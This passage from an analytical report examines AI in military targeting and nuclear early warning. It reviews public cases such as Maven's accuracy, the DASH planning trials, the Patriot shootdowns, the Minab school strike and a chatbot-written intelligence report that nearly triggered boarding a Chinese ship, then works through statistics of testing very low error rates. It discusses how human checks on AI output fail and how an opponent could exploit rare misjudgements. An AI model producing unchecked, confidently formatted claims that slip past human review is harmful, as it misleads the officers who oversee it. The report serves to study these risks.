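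The most important objection is that Payne's models and those of Rivera and colleagues acted as leaders, a role no government proposes to give them. In the ChinaTalk conversation, former State Department official Chris McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of NC3 altogether. He expects large benefits for early warning and wants only the decision to use nuclear weapons reserved for the president. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but expects them to influence judgements about targets and escalation. Rivera and colleagues add that a leader who relies on a model may carry out its proposals with little thought, leaving the model effectively in charge.

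That argument is plausible, but none of the four main studies tested it, because none gave a model's advice to human decision-makers and measured the effect. Lamparth and colleagues ran their human and simulated games separately. A follow-up study could give a model's advice to some expert teams but not others, and vary the wording of the question put to the model. If the teams' decisions changed with the wording, that would show that the inconsistency Shrivastava and colleagues measured can affect the decisions of the people who are supposed to guard against it.

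## Errors in military AI systems already in use

Armed forces already use image classifiers and language models in conventional operations, and some of the mistakes have become public. The record is less complete than laboratory results, but much of it comes from sensors in operational use and from staffs under actual time pressure. It is most relevant to indications-and-warning analysis and option planning.

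Mistakes involving military AI systems may come from the algorithm, the training data, the live data or what people did with the output, but reporters tend to call them all AI errors. More training data will not help if an officer failed to check a report.

### High confidence at an unfamiliar angle

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was correct about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%.

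If the system's detections typically had a confidence score of 90%, an officer who acted on 100 of them would expect about 10 mistakes but make about 75. A stricter alarm threshold would have helped little, because the wrong detections had high scores too.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. He was right that the data did not match the task. Collecting more pictures could fix such a mismatch, but an army can't photograph Russian or Chinese missiles as readily as a carmaker can photograph pedestrians. Still, the designers chose how the program calculated its confidence score, and the user would at least have been warned if they had chosen a method that lowered the score for unfamiliar views.

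The public account does not give the number of images in the test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so readers cannot tell which change lowered the score. A 2026 Air Force Times article that retells the case says the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

### Project Maven in different countries

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. The project has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a digital map on which staff can see detections and choose targets. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the project, says the system has about 179 data feeds (*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson, 2026). Over 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026 (*More than 100K personnel use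 Maven Smart System*, Harper, 2026).

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that the early software labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses, and a year later mistook trees in Afghanistan for people and rocks for buildings. The software improved, but the improvement did not carry over well to new places. The models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets.

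The most widely repeated measurement comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These conditions also make images harder for people to interpret, so the 30% figure should be compared with analysts' accuracy on the same images, which the article doesn't give.

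A rate of correct identifications also leaves out false detections, in which the software reports an object where there is none. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. If a rival dispersed 50 missile launchers over 10,000 square kilometres and the software found 30 of them, at the Ukrainian rate it would also report 100,000 things that were not launchers, so about one detection in 3,300 would be real. A quiet forest in peacetime might produce far fewer errors than a battlefield full of wrecks, but even one false detection per ten square kilometres would mean 1,000 of them alongside the 30 launchers.

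Most of these failures seem to come from faults in the training data that difficult live data exposed, and engineers could partly repair them. Manson describes how the American team supporting Ukraine in 2022 gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images. A conventional war keeps supplying such images, but a half-hour missile attack would be over before anyone had labelled the first ones.

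Maven has also outperformed people. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, it detected the man in less than a second. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how the software could prevent a death.

A correct detection can also lead to a wrong decision. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports on the October 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly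 detected a vehicle, but humans wrongly judged the people in it to be hostile. Humans must likewise judge the intent behind a detected missile launch.

Shabibi writes that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. This claim is weaker than the headline, since civilian deaths could also rise because of more strikes or strikes in more crowded places.

### Battle plans in eight seconds

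Option planning has better public evidence because the US Air Force tested it in a 2025 series of experiments called DASH. For DASH-2, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that would choose weapons for given targets. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude reported that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software was about 400 times as fast per plan.

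Some of the plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Claude's example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The software had left out a relevant fact, which Claude blamed on the developers' short deadline. This was an algorithm fault rather than a hallucination in the usual sense of an invented fact. The published accounts do not make clear which of the tools were learning systems, so the example may have more to do with incomplete rules than with bad training data.

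Henley's release for the Air Force, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive. It reports that the software was about as accurate as the human staff. One adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Both accounts can be true if the human plans were also often flawed.

The speed is less useful if officers have to check every plan. If checking one took a hypothetical two minutes, checking ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three of their own. Two of the companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No staff could read them all, so another program would have to choose which ones the officers saw, and a fault in that program would be hard to notice.

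DASH-3 followed that autumn and is the best evidence on the other side. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that 97% of the plans from the best of several AI tools were viable, compared with 48% of the plans that human staff took about 19 minutes to produce. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several caveats. The organisers deliberately gave the staff unfamiliar problems, and one participant was an airman with two years' training. Everyone worked with unclassified imitations of the real networks and data. The company behind the best tool had also standardised every spreadsheet in the briefing material beforehand and converted the written guidance into a form the software could handle, so the tool achieved its 97% with carefully prepared data.

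Weather is the most important gap. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the simulation could not fully include it, so the organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields. The high score in DASH-3 therefore does not show that the tools had stopped proposing infrared weapons in cloudy weather.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees Air Force command-and-control programmes, recommends narrow uses of AI because officers then know roughly what a right answer looks like. This is sensible advice for planning an airstrike, since officers who have planned many strikes will notice if the AI picks the wrong weapon. Nobody has comparable experience of nuclear war, so officers would be less able to notice errors from an AI system advising on nuclear options, however narrow its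 task.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Older automated weapons that did not use machine learning made similar errors. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. The British inquiry found that the software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, because its flight path met very broad criteria. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The battery had no data link to the wider network, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In early April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile.

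In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Iraq had fired only a handful of ballistic missiles at defended areas. With up to 60 batteries in the field, Patriot radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could occur. The panel also found that the system ran largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more control.

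Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about one in 20,000, which would be excellent for most image classifiers. At that rate, the warning system in the earlier example, which judges 1,000 events a year, would raise a false alarm about every 20 years.

The errors occurred because engineers had written criteria that were too broad, training had encouraged crews to trust the display, and the live data were faulty. In one case the data lacked an identification signal, and in the other they included a phantom missile.

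### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times, and most of the dead were children. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, The New York Times reported, citing American officials, that an investigation had found the United States responsible.

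The school, which had its own website, stood less than 100 yards from a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images showed that the school had been inside the compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information.

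More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. The evidence so far suggests that the cause was an old database entry, not AI. The entry is enough to explain the error, since a missile sent to those coordinates would have hit the school whether a computer or a clerk had passed them on. Former officials told Semafor that people were at fault for supplying Maven with stale data. In the terms used for the other cases, this was a fault in the live data that people failed to catch.

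AI could still have played a part. Air Force Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The model may have ranked the old entry highly, or written a fluent justification for attacking it, even if it did not cause the mistake about the building. No official account has confirmed this or ruled it out.

The pace of the campaign may also have mattered. American forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, over 13,000 in 38 days. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes this scale and pace as what was new about the war, since the United States had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history. According to GZERO Media (2026), the system could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, and Manson warns that people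 are losing the ability to cross-check. If one entry in 1,000 were dangerously out of date, the first day's targets would include about one such entry, and the first 38 days' about 13. Faster software can use more outdated entries before anyone checks them.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on target vetting, an optional step at which someone could have checked the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone vetted the targets. The Decoder's headline refers to a missed note that one of the targets was a school. If that is accurate, the correct information existed but did not reach the people who needed it, as happened with Norway's launch notice in 1995. The Pentagon had already cut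 staff whose job was to prevent and assess civilian casualties, according to Air Force Times.

A learning system might have prevented this strike. Software that compared each entry with recent satellite pictures, or searched the web for the site's name, could have flagged the school within seconds. Nuclear target lists that stay in use for decades could contain similar errors. Planners have had years to vet the existing lists, but they would have much less time to vet new options if software kept generating them during a crisis.

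### How a chatbot's answer reached a boarding party

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to an account by the news agency AFP that The Standard published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. Other outlets added little reporting of their own, so their agreement on the details does not confirm them.

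The episode began when Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii provided intelligence about the ship's manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the error.

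The analyst then used AI again, this time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* describes this as the kind of document military officials trust. It was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board.

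Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off.

Formatting the chatbot's answer as a standard report did as much harm as the error itself. If commanders had seen that the answer came from a chatbot, someone would probably have asked to see the manifest. In a standard report, it looked like an analyst's considered judgement. The chatbot had also merged the public and secret sources, so the two may have seemed to support the finding independently. An officer who wanted a second opinion would have had to separate the sources again and read each one. SAC's officers avoided this problem in June 1980 because they had direct sensor feeds.

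The evidence is too thin to call the error a hallucination, as several outlets do. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The model may have invented a connection or misread an ambiguous entry for equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, which would be faults of the algorithm. It may also have repeated a mistake in the intercepted signals, a fault of the live data, or followed a leading question, a fault of human use. Determining which happened would require the analyst's prompts and the original documents. The human fault is clearer from the sources' account, in which the analyst passed on a grave claim without checking it against the manifest.

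Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, and Central Command gave AFP no immediate comment. Engadget also asked the Defense Department for a response, according to its article *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. None of these accounts contains an official confirmation or denial.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one of the sources. Boarding a Chinese merchant ship would have caused a serious diplomatic crisis, but Beijing could have responded in many ways short of fighting. The United States made a similar mistake in 1993, with no chatbot involved, when it insisted that the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious and demanded an apology,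 but the dispute went no further.

Published accounts of the 2026 near miss do not include the reason officials took a closer look, so it is unclear whether the incident is reassuring. If every boarding requires a review of the underlying intelligence, human control worked as intended, though uncomfortably late. But the next false report might go undetected if this check happened only because one officer was curious.

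### Missing rules for checking AI-assisted intelligence

According to CNN's sources, different parts of the American government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, and no single standard governs how they verify what the tools produce. Tiền Phong's *Hé lộ sự cố Mỹ suýt tấn công tàu Trung Quốc* attributes this to several officials who know the subject. The Maritime Executive reports more narrowly that there are no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when staff identify and select targets. Individual agencies may still have their own rules. For example, an analyst in one command might have to declare the use of a chatbot while an analyst in another does not, and the officer who receives both reports could not tell the difference.

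The omission matters more as AI-written reports become normal. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (April 2026) quoted the agency's deputy director as expecting AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million people access to leading models. Without a common rule on labelling, an officer reading an intelligence report can no longer safely assume that a person drew its conclusions.

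One of CNN's sources said errors like the one about the ship had happened before in the intelligence community. Știrile ProTV adds that some senior officials, including supporters of military AI, think the tools have increased pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools. That is a plausible explanation for the errors, but older officials tend to think this of younger ones, and nobody has published figures that would test it.

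### Weighing the record

The table sets out where each account comes from and where the fault probably lay.

| Case | Source of the account | What is established | Probable fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target recogniser, 2021 | A general, on the record | About 25% right at 90% confidence in one test | Training data; confidence scores |
| Maven accuracy, published 2024 | Pentagon data, through Bloomberg | Overall rates, without sample sizes | Training data; difficult live data |
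| Syrian vehicle, 2019 | Shabibi and a survivor | Two deaths; the military disputes the claim of civilian harm | Human use, if the survivor is right |
| DASH-2, 2025 | A general and an Air Force release | Much faster plans, some unworkable | Algorithm |
| Patriot, 2003 | Official inquiries | Two allied aircraft shot down, three dead | Algorithm, live data and human use |
| Minab school, 2026 | Satellite images and unnamed officials | The strike and its location; no official explanation | Live data and human checking; role of AI unknown |
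| Chinese ship, 2026 | Four unnamed sources, through CNN | No official confirmation | Human use; chatbot's error of unknown origin |

Data and people account for more of the faults than algorithms do, but this may partly reflect who diagnosed them. Generals and former officials supplied several of the diagnoses, and using the wrong data is easier to admit than a flaw in an expensive system that the military intends to keep buying. The two Patriot cases have the most detailed diagnoses because governments published the findings of official investigations, but they are also the oldest cases and neither involves machine learning.

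The error rate can't be calculated from these incidents, because no public source says how often the systems are used without incident. If the ship report was one of ten equally serious errors in a year, and analysts wrote 1,000 reports with AI that year, then one in 100 was dangerously wrong. If they wrote a million, the rate was one in 100,000, which may well be lower than the rate for analysts working without AI. Over 100,000 people use Maven, so the number of uneventful uses must be large.

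Published successes have the same defect. A newsletter post by theiceman, *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, repeats claims from Manson's book that Maven helped detect and intercept over three dozen suspicious vessels, and that AI can classify a ship three times faster than an analyst. Without knowing how many innocent ships Maven flagged, readers cannot weigh these successes against the failures. The public record also omits chatbot mistakes that analysts catch and delete, and errors that nobody discovers, which could be more dangerous.

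Even low error rates in targeting would not carry over to nuclear warning. Manson reports that some military planners argue they could accept less accurate software in a naval war with China, because civilian ships would have left the area and nearly everything remaining would be hostile. In nuclear warning, almost nothing detected is hostile. Commanders can also learn by inspecting a bombed site, but warning crews have no equivalent.

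Nuclear warning has protections that targeting lacks. An outdated database entry was apparently enough to send a cruise missile to Minab. A false report from one analyst could not by itself cause a nuclear launch, because officers would look for confirmation from satellites and radars, and a president would have to give the order.

A false report could still do harm by changing how officers interpret a later alarm. In the earlier base-rate calculation, the chance that an alarm was true rose from 9% in ordinary times to 92% in a crisis. If an analyst's chatbot wrongly reported that a rival was moving warheads to its missile units, officers' confidence in an alarm could jump by the same amount, even if neither the sensors nor the rival's forces had changed.

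## How much testing an acceptable error rate would need

Unlike published incidents, a test can give an error rate, because testers count every event. But they need a great many events to establish a very low rate. The earlier base-rate calculation provides a target of one error in 100,000 events, which is the rate for a warning system that judges 1,000 events a year and raises one false alarm a century.

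### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a system reports an attack when it judges a harmless event. If the events are independent, the chance that it judges n of them correctly in a row is (1 − p)^n. A test without errors makes large values of p implausible, and statisticians usually rule out any value that would produce such a test less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the one for which

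(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: n error-free independent trials support, at 95% confidence, an error rate no higher than about 3/n.

Testing a system against the target of one error in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 error-free events, or 300 years at 1,000 events a year. NORAD's officers held about 2,500 routine missile display conferences a year in 1979 and early 1980, and even at that rate the test would take 120 years. If the system made one mistake during the test, the testers would need about 474,000 events in all.

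A system also needs an error rate well below the target to have a reasonable chance of passing. With an error rate of exactly one in 100,000, it would get through 300,000 events without an error only 5% of the time, compared with 74% for a system with an error rate of one in a million.

### Detection with few or no real cases

Similar reasoning gives a lower limit on the share of attacks that a system detects. If its detection rate is d, it catches all of k real cases with probability d^k. Setting this to 0.05 gives the lowest rate that remains plausible after a perfect test:

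d = 0.05^(1/k).

| Real cases, all detected | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One miss among 59 cases would lower the supported rate from 95% to 92%.

Developers of launch-detection software can find 299 real rockets to test it on, since states and companies now launch well over 200 into orbit every year. But there are no real cases for testing software that has to recognise preparations for a nuclear attack. With no test cases (k = 0), the chance of passing, d^k, is 1 whatever the detection rate d, so a system that would miss almost every attack is as certain to pass as a perfect one. Testers can use simulated attacks or past conventional ones instead, but they would then be measuring the detection rate for those attacks rather than for real nuclear ones.

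### Events that count for less than they seem

Both formulas assume that events are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the system will work. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

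Test events also tend to come in groups of similar cases. About half of recent orbital launches used the same rocket, SpaceX's Falcon 9, and a hundred successful detections of it are weak evidence about a missile with a different motor. Suppose that 300,000 harmless events come from 3,000 weather situations, each producing 100 nearly identical reflections that the system gets either all right or all wrong. That gives only 3,000 independent trials, which support an error rate of one in 1,000. A year of testing might include an alignment like the one behind the Soviet false alarm of 1983 only once or twice.

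Engineers can easily simulate 300,000 events, but their confidence in the result is limited by their confidence in the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini observe in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible and shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer is right. If engineers think there is a 10% chance that their simulator leaves out something important, even a billion simulated events without an error cannot justify much more than 90% confidence.

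Reusing the same test also weakens it. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its software on the same 300,000 events, and every version has a true error rate just above the target. Each has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the team will choose a version that passed.

An error rate is an average over the events that happen to occur, but an opponent who finds the one event in 100,000 that the system misjudges can stage it whenever they like. The system's safety then depends on how hard that event is to find and stage, which a count of error-free events does not measure.

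### Retraining

A test result applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini discuss ordinary programs that engineers repair after each failure. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it might be than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence except another long run without failures. They report that some large programs eventually reach a stage where a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

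Retraining a learning system changes more than most repairs do because it can alter every parameter in the model at once. As with the ResNet-50 copies, the retrained model may behave differently even if its test score is unchanged. Earlier evidence about the sensors, data links and written rules around the model still applies, since retraining leaves them the same. Engineers can also rerun old test events, but the more often they do, the more they tune the model to those events.

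If a ministry retrained its model every month, each version would judge about 83 live events. Even if a version made no errors, 83 events would support only the claim that its error rate is below one in 28. The ministry could stop retraining the model for years to collect more evidence, but the model would become outdated as rivals introduced new missiles and decoys.

### The limits of software testing

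Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed learning systems for nuclear warning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA study, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers would have to run one copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect a single failure.

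Finding and repairing faults does not shorten the required testing enough, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first and the rarer ones remain. In tests of a command-and-control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. Reliability improved less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

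The warning target is less demanding than the one for aircraft. One false alarm a century is about one per 900,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as "moderate reliability". They also make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and can be tested quickly. A warning system that assesses about three events a day could fall under this exception. If a computer takes a tenth of a second to process each recorded event, it can process 300,000 in under nine hours.

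The main obstacle is therefore a shortage of real events with reliable labels, not of computing time. Aviation has an advantage because 1,000 aircraft with the same software accumulate experience 1,000 times as fast as one, whereas a country normally has only one national warning system.

Littlewood and Strigini express the difficulty as a question of belief. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about a program and sees it work perfectly for a period t. By their calculation, the chance that it will work for a further period s is

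t / (t + s).

The observer should therefore give the program only a 50% chance of running without a false alarm for as long as it already has. After ten years without a false alarm, the chance of another century without one would be 10/110, or about 9%.

### Evidence from outside the test

Assessors usually have some prior knowledge, and Bayesian assessment lets them count it. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, prior evidence has the same effect as b additional error-free events, so the rule of three becomes p ≈ 3/(b + n). A ministry with prior evidence worth 250,000 events would need only 50,000 more.

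But it would have to justify that figure. A developer's good record adds less support than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that chance is 86%. No learning system has met a nuclear warning target on the public record, so n = 0 and the formula gives 50%, which reflects only the assessor's lack of information. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good record with a long test is better than relying on either alone, but not dramatically better.

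If two channels failed independently, testers would need only 3,000 error-free events from each to support a joint error rate of one in a million. Experiments with ordinary software give further reason to doubt this independence. Butler and Finelli describe a study in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every programmer. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that a second version improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much.

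A more promising arrangement combines a complex channel with one so simple that it may have no faults. Suppose the complex channel, a learning system, raises a false alarm once in 1,000 events, and assessors put the chance at 1% that the simple channel has any fault that could cause one. If an alarm requires both channels, and the assessors' uncertainty about one channel is unrelated to their uncertainty about the other, they can expect at most one false alarm in 100,000 events without measuring how often the channels fail together.

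The 1% figure would be hard to defend in practice. The lack of a predicted impact point helped to expose the moon echoes in 1960, but the falling rocket body that caused an alarm in 1979 had one, as a real missile would. Requiring both channels to agree also means that an attack goes unreported if either misses it.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a proof that a program produces a given output only if two modules agree. A proof like this would suit the part of a warning system that sends out alarms. It would not show that the learning system can tell a cloud from a rocket, because that would require a complete formal description of clouds, which nobody has. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that verification is feasible only if engineers design the system for it from the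 start. A ministry that wants provable parts would therefore have to keep them small and separate from the model.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, a new system receives live data alongside the existing one, but only evaluators see its output. This approach avoids the gap between simulation and reality, and it cannot cause a false alarm. Labeling harmless events also takes almost no effort, since every report of a nuclear attack so far has been false.

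The United States already puts new warning equipment through long trials before relying on it. *SBIRS*, a report from the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), describes the first of a new series of infrared warning satellites, which the Air Force launched in May 2011 and spent a year checking and tuning. DOT&E later reported that Strategic Command certified the satellite for the warning system in August 2013. The second satellite took only eight months from launch to acceptance.

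Trials of this length are useful for finding faults but too short to establish a very low error rate. At 1,000 events a year, the 27 months between the first satellite's launch and its certification would provide about 2,300 events, enough to support an error rate of one in 770. Engineers could also run the new software on old recordings. Fifty years of usable recordings would contain 50,000 events and support a rate of about one in 17,000, but only if the engineers had kept all of them out of the training data.

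Shadow operation cannot measure how well the system detects a nuclear attack unless one happens. It also does not test the officers, who may react to a false alarm differently once they trust the software. Shadow operation is therefore best suited to measuring the peacetime false alarm rate.

### Numerical limits for warheads

American nuclear weapons have had numerical safety limits since 1968. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) quotes the letter in which Carl Walske, chair of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set them out. In normal storage and operation, the chance that faulty components cause a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. In abnormal conditions such as a fire or a plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure. Both limits apply before the warhead receives the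 signal that prepares it for arming.

The accident record could never have shown that warheads met these limits. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none with a nuclear explosion. By the rule of three, this supports only the claim that the probability of a nuclear explosion is below about 9% per accident. The evidence is weaker still because some of the bombs lacked their nuclear cores. Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (2014) that safety engineers at Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories, recognised this problem in the late 1960s and decided to study how components behave in accidents.

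They found that circuit boards melted and wires touched in ways nobody had expected. The design rules they developed rely on simple physical features. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators, and switches open the path only in response to a complex signal that is extremely unlikely to occur by accident. Certain essential parts fail in a fire before the barriers do, so the weapon can no longer detonate.

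Engineers still could not test directly for a failure probability of one in a million. Wolfgang calls this almost impossible because it would take far more parts than the laboratories would ever build into weapons. Designers instead put two safety systems in series, each with a failure probability of no more than one in 1,000, and multiply the two probabilities. The calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, which Weaver says becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.

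Weaver suggests applying the lessons to command and control by adding more features that fail safe, which would reduce false positives. Equipment that transmits warnings could block malformed messages like those of June 1980, but the approach is harder to apply to judging whether an attack is under way. A damaged warhead is safe if it cannot explode, but a damaged warning system that sends no alert may miss an attack. Engineers can also measure the temperature at which a part melts, but they have no comparable measure of how far an input can differ from the training data before a model fails.

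### The missing limit for warning and decision support

No comparable official limit for nuclear warning or decision support has been found, although classified requirements may contain one. DOT&E says the warning satellites are meant to provide "reliable, unambiguous, timely, and accurate" information, but this description sets no numerical limit. DOT&E's *SBIRS HIGH* says the detailed assessments of their effectiveness are in a classified report. Even a limit on one sensor's false reports would not cover the whole chain, which includes the software that combines the reports and the people who interpret them.

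The closest public figure to an acceptable error rate comes from a proposal by Saltini and Pan (2024). *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* suggests that states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million a year. The proposal is modelled on the regulation of civil nuclear power, where the American regulator set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. To estimate the risk for nuclear command, analysts would draw up an event tree that starts with an error, such as an AI system reporting a threat that doesn't exist, and estimate the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it.

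If a learning system raised one false alarm a century, the remaining safeguards would have to keep all but one in 100,000 of these alarms from leading to a launch. NORAD's officers handled 147 possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980 without a launch, but that record supports only a failure rate below about one in 49. Analysts would have to fill the gap with judgement, and their final figure could look much more certain than it is. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk too high. They argue that trying to quantify it would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Agreement on any such number looks distant, since SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that states still lack a shared understanding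 of terms such as "human control".

Another approach is to limit how much anyone may rely on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1991 draft of British guidance for nuclear power stations, under which assessors could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that no single numerical limit suits every system, and they note that designers of a proposed British reactor required a failure probability of one in a billion for its protection system. A nuclear ministry could still apply the principle by assuming that its warning software has an error rate no lower than tests had shown. After 3,000 error-free events, for example, it would plan for one error in 1,000, or one false alarm a year.

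The existing warning system, with its human officers, could not pass the long test either. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch since the Thule radar began operating in 1960, but sixty-six years without an accidental launch support only the claim that the yearly probability of one is below about 4.5%. So it would be unfair to demand proof of one in ten million from a learning system alone, and a ministry might instead ask that the system make the overall risk no worse. But even this requirement is often ambiguous. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a new alarm system, whose effect on risk depends on how often it raises false alarms, how often it misses real dangers, how it presents information and how operators are trained to use it. A ministry cannot say which system is safer until it has weighed false alarms against missed attacks.

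## What data standards exist and what nuclear use would add

Tests alone cannot show that a system's error rate is low enough for nuclear warning, so a defence ministry would also have to judge how developers collected, labelled and protected their data. Standards bodies, regulators and armed forces have written rules for parts of this process. The general rules on data are mostly voluntary, and the strictest rules for nuclear weapon software mostly do not cover the systems that inform a president.

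### General standards for data and learning systems

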